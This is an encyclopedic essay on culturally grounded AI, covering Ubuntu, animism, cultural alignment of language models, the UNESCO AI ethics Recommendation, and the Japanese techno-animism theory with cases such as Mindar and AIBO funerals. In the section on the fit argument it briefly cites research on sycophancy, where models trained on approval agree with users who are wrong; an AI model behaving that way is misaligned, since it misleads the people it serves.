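# Culturally grounded AI: animism, Ubuntu and the use of cultural traditions in design

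## What it means to ground an AI system in a culture

Culturally grounded AI is artificial intelligence whose makers base its look, behaviour, values, data or governance on the practices or ideas of a particular community. The term covers both a phone keyboard built for African languages and the demand of Māori groups to control data about Māori life. *Cultural Incongruencies in Artificial Intelligence* (Prabhakaran, Qadri and Hutchinson, 2022) was an early paper to make the complaint behind such projects, that a handful of countries conceive and develop most AI, that the systems embed those countries' values, and that this causes problems when people elsewhere use them. Critics doubt that anyone can identify a single set of values for a community, or that users gain much when a designer tries to honour them.

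### Culture, animism and Ubuntu

A culture is the set of practices, norms and meanings that a group learns and passes on, though its members share them unevenly and dispute them. Anthropologists have never agreed on a definition. Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025), in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, collect several, from a "collective programming of the mind" to a system of people, places and practices. They note that people mostly follow their own culture by intuition and struggle to explain it. Natale, Biggio and Arora (2025), in *Global AI cultures*, follow the critic Raymond Williams's advice to speak of cultures in the plural, including those of social and economic groups within one nation.

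Many studies of AI use country of residence as a stand-in for culture because surveys record it. *Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) measured some of the variation within countries that is lost in a country average. It used cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology that estimates which answers a group leans towards and how much of the agreement among its members is explained by one shared viewpoint. The paper applied this method to World Values Survey answers from ten countries and to answers from ten language models prompted to respond for those countries. On questions about religious values in the five more ethnically mixed countries, the models leaned the same way as the people every time. But a single viewpoint explained about 17 percentage points more of the agreement among the models than among the people, so the models overstated how widely people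 share the majority view. Part of that gap may arise because five of the ten models belong to one family, Alibaba's Qwen.

Animism means treating some non-human things, such as animals, places or objects, as alive or as persons. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animism* describes it as a category of many conflicting traditions that share at least the idea that people can maintain social relationships with certain trees, lakes, mountains or animals. An animist need not think that every rock is a person. Swancutt (2019) notes in *Animism* that some animists attribute sentience to cars, robots or computers.

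Ubuntu is a southern African ethical tradition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hunhu/Ubuntu in the Traditional Thought of Southern Africa* gives its best-known maxim in Nguni, *umuntu ngumuntu ngabantu*, "a person is a person through other persons". According to 1000-Word Philosophy's *The African Ethic of Ubuntu* (2019), Ubuntu holds that people realise themselves only through others, whereas Aristotle thought they could also do so through solitary contemplation.

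A tradition becomes a design resource when designers use it as material. Coeckelbergh, a philosopher in Vienna, treats Ubuntu this way in *The Ubuntu Robot* (2022), where he asks what it would mean to build a robot on Ubuntu lines. He admits that a Western author who does this risks appropriating or romanticising the tradition, and he notes that "Ubuntu" is an umbrella word for practices that vary between ethnic groups. The term "design resource" does not fit a project that the holders of a tradition direct themselves, since they can change or refuse the brief.

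### How the subject formed

The earliest writing on grounding AI in a culture was about Japan. Commentators attributed the country's interest in humanoid robots to Shinto and Buddhist animism, and scholars then studied the engineers. One of these scholars, Selma Šabanović, found a "relational" approach to design in how Japanese roboticists talk and work, which Coeckelbergh traces to a relational view of the self. Natale and colleagues object to the stereotype that grew up around this writing, noting that people in many countries form attachments to social robots and virtual characters.

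Between about 2018 and 2022, African and Indigenous authors shifted the discussion from why one nation likes robots to who gets to decide what a system is for. Sabelo Mhlambi, a technologist and fellow at Harvard, drew on Ubuntu in 2020 to argue that technology should aim to end inequality and that the most disenfranchised people should take part in making it. Steen's *Digital technology for people* recounts that Mhlambi also founded Bhala, a company whose free keyboard corrects and completes text in Zulu, Xhosa, Shona, Swahili and other African languages. Around the same time, a mainly Indigenous group from Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the United States held two workshops on AI. They required, among other things, that developers design systems in partnership with Indigenous communities. One subgroup compared making computer hardware with building a Lakota sweat lodge, where the builders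 give something of value in exchange for each thing they take. For a computer, that would mean paying miners fairly, giving them safe conditions and repairing the land afterwards.

Anthropologists worried about stereotyping from early on, and *Global AI Ethics* (2019) opens with a working definition of culture meant to prevent it. Ubuntu became so popular in AI ethics that Afrika Techno Policy's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) asked whether the word still added anything.

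Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, much of the research has moved to language models and to cultural alignment, which is how closely a model's answers match the values that people of a given culture report. The methods are faster and the samples larger, but the older questions about control remain. *The Culture Funnel* (2026) criticises most current techniques for assuming that developers can add cultural grounding to a finished model.

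### Five places where culture enters a system

Culture can enter an AI system through its appearance and language, its manners, the values behind its decisions, its data and who controls them, and the institutions that govern it. These can be very different from one another. Suppose, for example, that a clinic in a small town where families decide about treatment together gives its older patients a health assistant on a phone or small speaker. The assistant explains prescriptions, gives reminders and helps people prepare for appointments.

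The custom in this invented town is a real one. For *I Do Not Believe We Should Disclose Everything to an Older Patient*, Mussie, Kaba and colleagues (2024) interviewed 20 older patients and 26 health professionals in Addis Ababa in 2021. Several described families making treatment decisions for patients who were well able to decide for themselves. One woman refused an amputation but had it after she grew tired of resisting her relatives.

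Appearance and language are the easiest things to change. An assistant can speak a town's dialect and show kitchens like the ones there. Language matters when patients cannot follow their doctor, which older people in Addis Ababa complained about. But many designers stop at these changes. *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (2024) faults research on human-computer interaction for often viewing culture as a matter of usability or interface design. Participants in the workshops behind *Beyond Bias* (2026) warned that generated output can be accurate in style but miss a practice's social and historical meaning to the people who keep it.

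A culturally grounded assistant also needs manners. It should know whether to greet the grandmother before the son who is holding the phone, and which form of "you" to use with her. Koch and Giunchiglia (2026), in *Plurification in/of language technology*, give honorifics and forms of address as cases where a literal translation keeps the content but loses the respect. They add that a form one community finds respectful may strike another as intrusive. Manners can also persuade. A health professional in Addis Ababa told the interviewers about persuading patients whose religious fasts clashed with their medicines by calling them "mother" or "father" and offering to kneel and pray with them. An assistant with the same manners would be able to persuade people too.

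The values behind an assistant's decisions show when people disagree. The grandmother tells the assistant that she does not want the operation, and an hour later her son asks it to help book one. Does it tell him what she said? If the family asks it to keep a diagnosis from her, does it comply? Whatever the assistant does is an answer, even if nobody in the town chose it. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave three commercial models ten personal dilemmas, one of them about questioning a doctor, on behalf of users from ten countries. On a five-point scale, the advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than the study's survey benchmarks, though for Japan it was less individualist than the benchmark. This suggests that the models lean individualist by default. It is weak evidence about medical advice, because the benchmark for the doctor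 dilemma was a survey item that the study classed under authority in general.

Developers make decisions about data that users never see. They choose whose voices to record to train the speech recognition, and whether to include old people with few teeth. They also decide where the grandmother's conversations are stored and whether her daughter may read them. Giving an account one owner and one password already assumes that the conversations belong to one person. Communities can lose control of their data even in projects that start well. Koch and Giunchiglia praise a translation project for African languages in which speakers shared in the decisions about data, but observe that it left the data open for anyone to exploit. The Māori Data Sovereignty Network takes a firmer position. The Treaty of Waitangi of 1840 promised Māori chiefs authority over their *taonga*, or treasures, and Steen's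 account of the network's position implies that data about Māori life remain taonga even when a foreign company stores them abroad.

Finally, someone has to approve the assistant, hear complaints about it and be able to switch it off. That could be the clinic, a ministry, a council of elders or a vendor on another continent. People interviewed for *Lost in Translation* (2026) said that governance frameworks can impose one reading of an ethical value and override local law and custom. Local institutions also have their own positions. The Ethiopian Medical Association's 2010 guidance tells doctors to make sure that the patient *or* the family has understood a prescription, but it bars researchers from enrolling a competent person who has not freely agreed. A developer who wanted to follow "Ethiopian values" on the role of the family would therefore find two different rules in the same document.

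A system can do well in one of these places and badly in another. The assistant might speak the dialect flawlessly while its maker sells the recordings, or a town committee might govern it strictly even though it talks like a foreign textbook. Koch and Giunchiglia, who divide language technology into similar layers, conclude that most research has so far addressed outputs and representation and left power and governance unresolved.

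### Three kinds of claim

A developer might defend the assistant by saying that families here decide together, so it should defer to the family, and that patients will be better off as a result. This argument makes three claims that each need separate support: a descriptive claim (people here believe V), a normative claim (a system here should follow V) and a causal claim (following V makes users better off).

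The descriptive claim needs evidence from surveys, interviews or long observation of the people concerned, and that evidence should include their disagreements as well as the average. *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients*, a 2026 review, reports that most older Korean and Japanese adults in the studies it covers preferred to leave medical decisions to their families. This is the right sort of evidence, but the review defines such decisions as ones made for a patient whose capacity is impaired, so the preference may not hold for lucid patients. Averages also hide individual differences. In *Attitudes and Perceptions on Advance Care Planning Among Chinese-Speaking Older Australians*, a 77-year-old woman from Hong Kong said that her sons had no right to tell her what to do, and a 76-year-old man from mainland China wanted a unanimous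 decision with his wife.

People's behaviour is weaker evidence of their beliefs than it looks. In *Culture in the Code*, Schmer-Galunder (2026) argues that nobody can simply infer values from behaviour, and uses an old example from philosophy and anthropology, that a twitch and a wink are the same movement of the eyelid. In Addis Ababa, Mussie and colleagues found that families made the final decisions partly because they paid the medical bills, and they suggest that public health insurance might give patients more say. If they are right, some of what looks like a communal value is dependence on relatives' money, and a developer who built the custom into software would preserve that dependence.

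A survey is not enough to establish the normative claim. The claim needs a moral premise, for instance that a community is entitled to tools that respect its customs, or that a competent patient's refusal outranks everyone else's wishes. Anyone making the claim must defend that premise against people who reject it, including people inside the community. *Translation of bioethics across cultural borders*, a study of palliative care in mainland China, describes a man of 97 who had told his doctor that he did not want intubation if his breathing failed again with little hope of recovery. When his condition worsened, his son insisted on it. Doctors intubated him twice and cut an opening in his windpipe, and he died soon after. Families have the final say in such wards, but that does not settle whether the doctors should have obeyed the son. The case also does not count against every family decision.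 Some patients want their children to choose, and an assistant that deferred to those children would be doing what the patient asked.

To test the causal claim, researchers could give some clinics an assistant that involves the family and others one that deals only with the patient, then compare missed doses, hospital admissions, quarrels and regrets. Asking users whether they like the assistant would not be enough, because people can like an assistant that doesn't help them. Testimony from practitioners is weaker still. One health professional in Addis Ababa described telling older patients with HIV that they had a different disease, while privately working with their families, and called the results great. But the professional was judging the results of their own deception, and no one knows how those patients would have fared if they had been told the truth.

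Even in a good trial, researchers have to define "better off" beforehand, which raises the normative question again. Another health professional in the same study recalled Orthodox Christian patients who died after refusing amputation because they wanted to die with a whole body. A trial that measured only survival would count each of those deaths as a failure of the assistant, and the patients might not have agreed.

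## Arguments for building local values into AI

The simplest argument for building local values into AI has a single premise, that people in a place hold certain values, and concludes that AI used there should follow them. *Culturally-attuned AI* argues that because one culture may reject what another accepts, AI systems must adapt to the culture around them. *Value systems of artificial intelligence and university students* starts from a measured difference between the values that language models rank highest and those that students rank highest, and calls for "cultural filters" in AI.

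This inference moves from a descriptive claim to a normative one and is invalid as it stands. Most people in a district may believe that daughters should not inherit, and it may still be wrong for a legal chatbot there to hide a daughter's claim from her. The inference would be valid with the added premise that AI should follow whatever values the surrounding culture holds, but few people would accept that premise without exceptions. *PLURAL* (2026), a dataset of national values, avoids the mistake by recording the values people reported in surveys and leaving others to decide what to do about the controversial ones. *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (2025) criticizes much alignment research for equating morality with following people's preferences.

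Four better arguments put something more defensible in place of that second premise.

### The neutrality argument

1. Every AI system involves value choices, such as what it optimises, what it refuses and what it assumes when a user leaves something out.
2. If its makers do not take those values from the community that uses it, they take them from somewhere else, usually from themselves.
3. It is wrong to impose outside values on a community without a good justification.
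4. So makers should take a system's values from the community that uses it, unless they have a good justification for doing otherwise.

There is good evidence for the first premise. In the doctoral thesis *Automating Ambiguity*, Birhane (2021) examined the most cited papers published at two leading machine-learning conferences in four years between 2008 and 2019, and identified 67 values in them. The most common was performance, followed by building on past work, generalisation and efficiency. Even technical-sounding values like these involve choices about how to treat people, since a welfare office that optimises for efficiency is also deciding how long to listen to each applicant. On the second premise, Schmer-Galunder observes that alignment with "human" values often means alignment with Western ones. In Times Higher Education's *In post-colonial Africa, the ethical neutrality of AI is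 pure fantasy* (2026), the film-maker and academic Agnieszka Piotrowska gives a historical reason for suspicion: colonial governments used communication systems to watch and classify their subjects, and dismissed local ways of knowing as superstition.

Critics can accept all this and still reject the conclusion, since a value's origin does not determine whether it is good. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that accuracy is judged against reality and competence by results, regardless of who valued them first. A correct dose of malaria medicine is not an imposition just because the dosing chart came from Geneva. Also, if no system is neutral, then a localised one isn't either. It carries the values of whoever localised it, and people who disagree with those values have to live with it too.

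A defender can reply that many choices have no such benchmark, such as whether career advice should give weight to what a young person's parents want. Kazeev and Phan themselves count individualism versus collectivism as a legitimate difference of this kind. On such questions, makers who simply follow their own habits should give their users a reason. The argument therefore places a burden of proof on makers, which is less than many people who cite it want. It also doesn't show that every outside influence is harmful. The bioethicist Jantina de Vries told Piotrowska that people often oversimplify the debate about data workers in Kenya who work for big technology companies. The workers need better protection, she said, but the jobs also bring income where there is little other work.

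### The fit argument

1. People understand, trust and benefit from a system more when it fits their norms.
2. Makers should build systems that work well for the people who use them.
3. So makers should fit systems to local norms.

Practitioners most often argue that AI needs to fit the local culture to work well. The people interviewed for *Human-AI Interaction in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* thought users would accept a system only if it fit their culture, and one asked whether a proposed system would "respect the culture and tradition of that particular region". Kazeev and Phan, who object to aligning AI with whatever people happen to prefer, accept much of the argument. If a user asks whether a contract is enforceable without naming a country, the system needs to assume the right law or ask which country's law applies. They also consider advice about old age incompetent if it ignores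 a culture's reliance on family.

But people can accept a system that does them no good. Kazeev and Phan point to research on sycophancy, the tendency of models trained on human approval to agree with users who are wrong. A system can also help its user while harming others. They cite a 2019 Transparency International survey in which 54% of people in Lebanon had used *wasta*, or personal connections, to get public services. An assistant that coached job-seekers in wasta would fit local practice and might well get them jobs, but it would leave people without connections worse off.

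The argument can withstand this objection if "work well" refers to outcomes for everyone affected. Its first premise then becomes a factual claim about a particular system in a particular place, which only trials can settle. If a system that fit local values poorly worked better, the argument would support using it. Anyone who thinks a community deserves tools that respect its customs, even if they perform worse, needs a different argument.

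### The self-government argument

1. Communities have a right to decide how they are governed.
2. AI systems that screen loans, rank patients or moderate speech govern people, just as officials doing the same work would.
3. So communities have a right to decide how such systems treat them.

*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* applies this reasoning to international rules. It compares AI regulation that leaves out the global South with colonial rule, which forced an imperial power's customs on conquered peoples. It also warns of hermeneutical injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for the wrong done to people who lack a fair share in making the concepts they need to explain their situation. History has disrupted the concepts that some peoples reason with, so taking part in negotiations may help them little if the discussion has to be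 in somebody else's terms.

The conclusion is that a community has the right to decide which AI systems it uses and how, whether or not its choices follow tradition. It might choose a foreign system, or use a new one to break with an old custom. An outsider who overruled that choice in the name of the community's heritage would be violating that right.

Governments can abuse this argument. Wong's *Cultural Differences as Excuses?* (2020) describes how a government can appeal to culture to excuse a violation, claiming either that its people never valued privacy or that they value something that conflicts with it, such as state intervention. Coeckelbergh (2025) adds that nationalists can take over ethical principles for their own purposes. The natural reply is that the right belongs to the community, so rulers who silence its members cannot invoke it. A defender who gives this reply must also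 say whom a government has to consult, and how, before it can claim that a community has decided.

### The insight argument

1. There are moral truths about relationships and communities that an ethics centred on the individual tends to miss.
2. Some traditions, Ubuntu among them, have seen these truths more clearly.
3. Makers of AI should take account of moral truths wherever they find them.
4. So makers of AI should learn from those traditions.

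Afrika Techno Policy notes that writers often present Ubuntu as a complement to Western individualism, or a correction of it. Agbenonwossi (2026), in *Decolonizing artificial intelligence ethics*, treats African philosophy as a source of moral reasoning rather than a way of adapting other people's reasoning to African conditions. This difference matters in practice, for example in deciding whether to use care robots. Van Norren (2020), in *The ethics of artificial intelligence through the lens of Ubuntu*, argues that caring for old people helps the carers to develop as moral persons, so a care robot may deprive both the carers and the old people of something. If that is true, it is a reason for caution in a Rotterdam nursing home as much as in a Zulu household. The argument that Ubuntu offers moral insight therefore does not support building values into AI because they are *local*.

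Yilma (2025), in *Ethics of AI in Africa*, doubts that Ubuntu offers clear enough lessons. A developer cannot tell from "a person is a person through other persons" what to build. When advocates list more specific values, such as solidarity and consensus, Yilma sees little evidence that these are distinctively African. Yilma also read the five African national AI strategies that were available in English and found that only Benin's came close to Ubuntu, though it did not use the word.

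The strategies are evidence of what governments adopted, which has little bearing on whether Ubuntu is true. An insight can also belong to more than one tradition. Birhane reaches a relational ethics partly through Black feminist thought and theories of embodied cognition. The charge of vagueness is more serious, but it also applies to better-established ideas. *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics* makes the same complaint about dignity, and Coeckelbergh cites critics who note that people have used dignity both to defend and to oppose care robots. An advocate of Ubuntu still has to state the supposed truth precisely enough for others to test it, and then argue for it without treating the tradition's age as proof.

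### Relativism, pluralism and contextualism

A person can want local values in AI without being a moral relativist, though people often assume otherwise. Relativists think that moral claims are true or false only relative to a culture, so "the family should decide" can be right in one town and wrong in the next, with no further question about which town is correct. Pluralism and contextualism are milder views. Pluralists think that there are several sound values, which different ways of life may combine differently, and that some ways of life are still wrong. Contextualists think that one principle can require different acts in different places, as when respect for a patient means using her first name in one clinic and her title in another. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher uses "contextualism" for a stronger view. According to *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care*, he holds that people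 should not judge remote societies by outside standards, but denies that this is "an indifferentist relativism".

Relativism would come closest to justifying the one-premise inference, although it would not settle which culture's standards bind a foreign company. It would also defeat three of the four arguments. If morality is relative to culture, a society that approves of conquest does nothing wrong by its own standards when it imposes its values on others, and it can just as easily deny that its neighbours have a right to govern themselves. A relativist also cannot say that individualist ethics misses anything.

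The neutrality argument depends on pluralism, the view that more than one set of values can be sound. If a community's values are sound, outsiders need a reason to replace them. Coeckelbergh traces this pluralist position to the information ethicists Charles Ess and Rafael Capurro, who wanted cultures to find common ground through dialogue. Capurro took from the religious thinker Raimon Panikkar the idea that no culture is complete in itself. The fit argument, whose one principle is to build what works, requires only contextualism. The self-government argument depends on a universal right, though communities may exercise it through different institutions. The insight argument depends on moral truths that apply across cultures, and it is compatible with pluralism if people in each tradition recognize some of those truths.

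Some writers hope to avoid the dispute by pointing to what cultures share. An article published by the United Nations University argues that ethical judgements across cultures are more similar than different, and that common values include honesty and compassion. *Positive Alignment* (2026) suggests building on values that recur across many cultures, such as safety and the ability to form relationships. Agreement makes cooperation easier, but it doesn't show that a value is right, because male authority over women also recurs across many cultures.

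### A majority that denies equal treatment

Suppose most people in a district think a married woman should not borrow money without her husband's permission, and a bank there wants an AI loan assistant that enforces the custom. Such norms are common. Kazeev and Phan cite acceptance of wife-beating in specified circumstances, caste segregation in India, and the 67 countries that criminalize consensual same-sex activity. They estimate that well over two billion adults live in countries where most survey respondents oppose accepting gay people, though this figure appears to count whole national populations, including people who disagree with the majority.

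The neutrality argument does not settle this case, because an assistant that lends to women on equal terms overrides the majority, while asking for the husband's permission overrides the women. If anything, the argument favours the women, who have had less chance to shape the custom. The fit argument depends on whose results count. An assistant that asks for the husband's permission might please husbands and the bank but fail the women, who are half the people it was supposed to serve.

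Contextualism is more useful because it shows how a designer can respond to local conditions without adopting the local norm. For example, if a woman risks violence when her husband finds out about a loan, the principle of equal access to credit may require a hidden notification or an interview at the branch, though these measures would be pointless in another town.

The self-government argument could support the custom if the district voted for it. But the women also have a right to decide, and a decision that excluded them would not be the community's. Even if the women voted and most of them approved, the woman who wanted a loan would still have lost something that her neighbours had no right to vote on, so anyone who uses this argument has to limit what majorities may decide. The insight argument leaves more room to criticise the custom, because a designer can learn from a tradition about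 caring for the old and still reject what it teaches about wives.

Kazeev and Phan respond to such cases with three tiers. Language, formality and other surface matters should vary freely, and so should legitimate trade-offs, such as the one between direct and indirect communication. The third tier is a fixed floor: the system should be competent, and must be accurate, honest and lawful. They clearly want this floor to exclude sexism, but it is hard to see how it does. An assistant could state the husband's-permission rule accurately, apply it honestly and comply with a local law that required it. Kazeev and Phan also say that values about gender roles have no external benchmark, and the lack of a benchmark is half of their test for a legitimate trade-off. To exclude sexism, they need a premise about equality, which the floor doesn't include.

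### A floor of rights: the UNESCO Recommendation

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) provides that premise. UNESCO New Zealand's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Recommendation* calls it the first global standard on AI ethics and notes that all 193 member states adopted it in 2021. States apply it voluntarily.

Human rights and dignity are the minimum standard, and communities may add to it in their own way. Under paragraph 14, individuals or groups may define "quality of life" for themselves, provided that nobody's rights are violated. Under paragraph 65, states should take local customs and religious traditions fully into account, "with due regard to the precedence and universality of human rights". Any limit on a right must be lawful, reasonable, necessary and proportionate (paragraph 11), and nothing in the text may be read as approval for acts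 against human rights (paragraph 141).

The loan assistant fails on these terms, since under paragraph 90 states should keep gender stereotypes and discriminatory bias out of AI systems. The bank could still have it speak the local language, follow religious rules about interest or offer loans to groups of neighbours. A foreign supplier would be in a harder position, because under paragraph 120 companies from countries with ethical standards should keep to them when they export AI to countries without such standards, while also respecting the importing country's law. If that law required a husband's signature, the supplier could not do both and might have to give up the sale.

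Many critics object that rights are a Western export. Wong warns that a rights approach may not apply straightforwardly outside the West and is philosophically incomplete if it ignores culture. Coeckelbergh agrees that Western countries have often shaped the rights agenda, and that cultures that emphasise the collective may give less weight to individual rights. Dignity, the foundation of UNESCO's list, has roots in Western philosophy and Christianity.

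As with accuracy, though, an idea's origin does not determine its worth, and a woman in the district can want a loan without being Western. Chatham House recommends human rights as an existing and flexible baseline. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum's approach, which Coeckelbergh discusses, allows still more variation. Under it, every society should secure certain basic capabilities for its members but may do so in its own way. Coeckelbergh also considers a fallback if moral agreement proves impossible, with states accepting a few minimal rules out of self-interest, to avoid conflict. However, an agreement between governments would do little for people whose own government mistreats them.

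A floor also leaves much undecided. Canca (2019), in *AI & Global Governance*, argues that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights cannot replace ethics, and the clinic assistant described earlier is an example of why. Under paragraph 121, developers of health AI should consider the importance of a patient's relationships with her family, and under paragraph 73, individuals have rights over their personal data. Neither paragraph settles whether the assistant should encourage the grandmother to talk to her son about the operation.

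### Van Norren's Ubuntu reading

Dorine van Norren, a researcher at Leiden University who had coordinated UNESCO affairs for the Netherlands, examined the same project from an Ubuntu perspective. Her 2020 draft takes a preliminary study that UNESCO's advisory commission on the ethics of science published in 2019, two years before the Recommendation, and sets an Ubuntu counterpart beside each of its principles. The counterpart to human rights is human relations, including those with past and future generations. Autonomy belongs to the group as well as the individual, and democracy means participation and consensus more than elected representatives.

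*The ethics of artificial intelligence, UNESCO and the African Ubuntu perspective* (van Norren, 2022) concludes that individual human rights, sustainability and good governance, which it treats as universal, may not be fully compatible with Ubuntu's relational outlook. Privacy is the clearest example. On van Norren's reading, Ubuntu favours openness towards members of the group and stronger privacy protection for the group as a whole. A draft of the article extends this openness to medicine. A clinic assistant built on these lines would protect a family's information from the company that runs the assistant, but would not protect a grandmother's information from her family. A loan assistant would tell a husband about his wife's application.

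Consensus might give someone who disagrees a veto, or it might mean that her relatives keep pressing her until she gives in, as happened to the woman in Addis Ababa who finally accepted an amputation.

One compromise is to share information within the family by default and let each person turn this off. This would keep much of the relational practice for people who value it. Someone who puts the group first could fairly object that letting each person opt out already puts the individual first, and those who defend a minimum of individual privacy should admit this. Their best argument for giving the individual the final say is the case of a woman who needs a loan that her husband would forbid.

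The adopted Recommendation includes some relational language. Paragraph 23 describes every human as part of "a greater whole" that thrives when each of its parts can thrive. According to Yilma, the South African philosopher Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, one of the 24 experts who drafted the text, said the group added this section to reflect Ubuntu, Buddhism and Taoism. In the Rathenau Instituut's *Trustworthiness of AI is mainly a socio-technical concept*, she said that starting from values had let in nuances that a dominant Northern vision would have left out. But paragraph 22 requires interconnectedness to be consistent with human rights, so the Ubuntu material adds to the human rights baseline without changing the order of priority that van Norren questioned. Yilma objects that the text gives no guidance on what interconnectedness means in practice.

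### Who speaks for a community

Six of the 24 drafters came from Africa, by Yilma's count. Van Norren points out that consulting African states does not guarantee consulting African philosophers or sages, and that many of the experts have had a Western education. Governments may also be less enthusiastic about Ubuntu than philosophers are. South Africa led the work on a continental AI blueprint, but Yilma found no trace of Ubuntu in it. A developer who asked for "African values" could therefore get different answers from a ministry and a philosophy department, and users might give others.

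Counting everyone's preferences does not always help. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) recalls a well-known result from social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, that there are limits to how far any method can combine conflicting values into one ranking. Imagine that the clinic's town has three groups of equal size, which rank who should have the final say over treatment:

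| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elders | Family | Doctor | Patient |
| Middle-aged people | Doctor | Patient | Family |
| Young people | Patient | Family | Doctor |

Two of the three groups prefer the family to the doctor, two prefer the doctor to the patient, and two prefer the patient to the family. Whichever option the town picks, a majority would prefer another, and whoever sets the order of the votes can determine the result. Commercial developers seldom hold a vote. Kazeev and Phan write that "aligned to aggregate preference" in practice means aligned to whichever preferences developers happened to sample with their budget for human raters.

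*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* describes how to avoid part of the problem by letting different people set their own targets instead of merging them into one. This suits choices that mainly affect one person. For example, each patient can tell the assistant who may see her record and who should be present when it explains a diagnosis, without the town having to agree. The approach doesn't work for rules that bind everyone, such as the lending terms of a district's only bank, because someone has to decide who takes part in setting them. UNESCO's paragraph 47 calls for meaningful participation by marginalised groups and respect for Indigenous peoples' self-governance of their data. In the loan case, this would mean at least that married women take part in the decision and can speak without their husbands in the room.

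## The claim that animism makes Japan friendly to robots

The best-known claim about how culture shapes attitudes to machines is that Japanese people welcome robots because of the country's animist traditions. Writers use "techno-animism" to mean both the extension of animist attitudes to machines and the theory that this is typical of Japan. Engineers and officials have found the theory useful, but historians have found little to support it, and people who build or mourn robots in Japan often give other reasons for what they do.

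### From a design congress to a theory about Japan

In his keynote lecture to a 1973 world congress of industrial designers in Kyoto, the anthropologist Tadao Umesao said that animism, which scholars had treated as a primitive form of religion, was still alive in Japan. He said that development was destroying the woods and fields where the gods used to live, but that the gods had begun to move into the buildings, machines and tools of the cities. As evidence, he cited the New Year customs of hanging sacred ornaments on cars and bicycles and setting out rice cakes for the telephone and the television. Kureha (2021), in *日本人とロボット* ("The Japanese and Robots"), a critical study of the theory, found no earlier statement of it than Umesao's.

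The anthropologist Takuji Okuno introduced the name ten years later in an essay. He used it to mean that people treated machines as companions, much as East Asians had once treated animals and plants. He credited Buddhism for this, and contrasted it with a Christian habit in Western Europe of ranking humans above everything else. The historian of science Mitsukuni Yoshida emphasized Shinto, Japan's native religion, more in a 1985 book published by the car maker Mazda. One of his examples was that factory workers named the robots beside them.

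*'Rinri'* (Kitano, 2006) predicted that belief in robot spirits would make autonomous robots easier to accept and guidelines for them easier to write. *Rinri* is the Japanese word for ethics, which Kitano takes to mean the reasonable way of keeping human relationships in order. Owners in pre-modern Japan often marked a tool with their name and the date of its first use, when it was believed to acquire a spirit. On this view, a robot that worked closely with one owner for years could acquire a spirit too, and the two would live in harmony. Kitano reports that in December 2005 the robot company Tmsuk took its humanoid Kiyomori to a Shinto shrine to pray for safety and for the industry's success. The trade ministry was then forecasting a robot market of up to 6.2 trillion yen by 2025.

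Foreign scholars gave the theory a wider audience. Anne Allison's *Millennial Monsters*, a 2006 book about Japanese toys, described an "animist unconscious" in a popular culture where spirits, robots and animals live side by side. She thought that capitalism, as well as religion, gave goods their enchantment. Robert Geraci wrote in the same year that Japanese people enjoy having robots around partly because Shinto teaches that the world is full of *kami*, or sacred beings, and robots share in that sanctity. In 2010 Jennifer Robertson, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, called robots "living things within the Shinto universe". Gygi (2018) quotes all three in *Robot Companions* to disagree with them.

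In *Techno-animism in Japan*, Jensen and Blok (2013) used Japanese examples for "theoretical experimentation" on the work of Bruno Latour, a French thinker who rejected the usual division between active people and passive things. They argued that Shinto could take his ideas beyond their European and Catholic background. This is a more modest use of the theory, because it does not depend on every Japanese person believing in kami. It still depends on sound examples, and Gygi found some of theirs misleading.

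### A preaching android, robot funerals and an assistant with two souls

Kōdaiji, a Zen temple in Kyoto, worked with roboticists at Osaka University to develop Mindar, a preaching android that represents Kannon, the bodhisattva of compassion. According to Kureha, its designer, Kōhei Ogawa, told the BBC that Japanese people can find a god in any kind of object. *Toward an Affective Sense of Life* (White and Katsuno 2021), which draws on fieldwork among priests and robot engineers, reports a different explanation from the temple's head monk, Tenshō Gotō. In his account, Mindar is a teaching aid and does not need a spirit. Gotō said that statues have always helped to spread Buddhism, but nobody had updated them for roughly two thousand years. He and his colleagues liked to say, usually with a laugh, that nothing could express Buddhist teaching better than a robot with no attachment to its body.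 He had first wanted to recreate the historical Buddha with machine learning, but engineers at Google and Microsoft told him they could not do it yet, so he settled for an android that explains the Heart Sutra's teaching about emptiness.

The funerals for AIBO, Sony's robot dog, look like better evidence for the theory. Sony launched AIBO in 1999 and sold the first 5,000 in Japan within twenty minutes. It discontinued the line in 2006 and also stopped repairing the dogs. A former employee, Nobuyuki Norimatsu, then set up a repair company called A-FUN, whose staff call repairs "surgery" and the robots that supply spare parts "organ donors". Some owners found it hard to part with an AIBO that was beyond repair, so Norimatsu asked Bungen Ōi, a Buddhist priest he had heard on the radio, to hold memorial services. At a service in 2018, White watched Ōi chant over 109 robots on a long altar to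 release their spirits from their bodies. A-FUN's employees, who outnumbered the owners, then boxed up the robots and sent them off for parts.

Such services have precedents in Japan, where people have held rites for worn-out sewing needles since at least the Edo period, which began in 1603. But Ōi said that no other priest held a ceremony like his, and he wrote its closing prayer himself, with a passage on Norbert Wiener's cybernetics. His account of how he came to feel as he did also conflicts with the theory, in which such feelings come from tradition. Ōi had learned in his Buddhist studies that mountains, rivers, grasses and trees all have Buddha-nature, but he did not understand what this meant until he encountered AIBO. White and Katsuno conclude that sensing life in a machine is a capacity people learn, often through play. Ōi might not fully agree, because his prayer also praises a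 sensibility that he considers peculiar to the Japanese. We can't infer much about the wider public from either view, because priests and AIBO owners who attend robot funerals are an unusual group.

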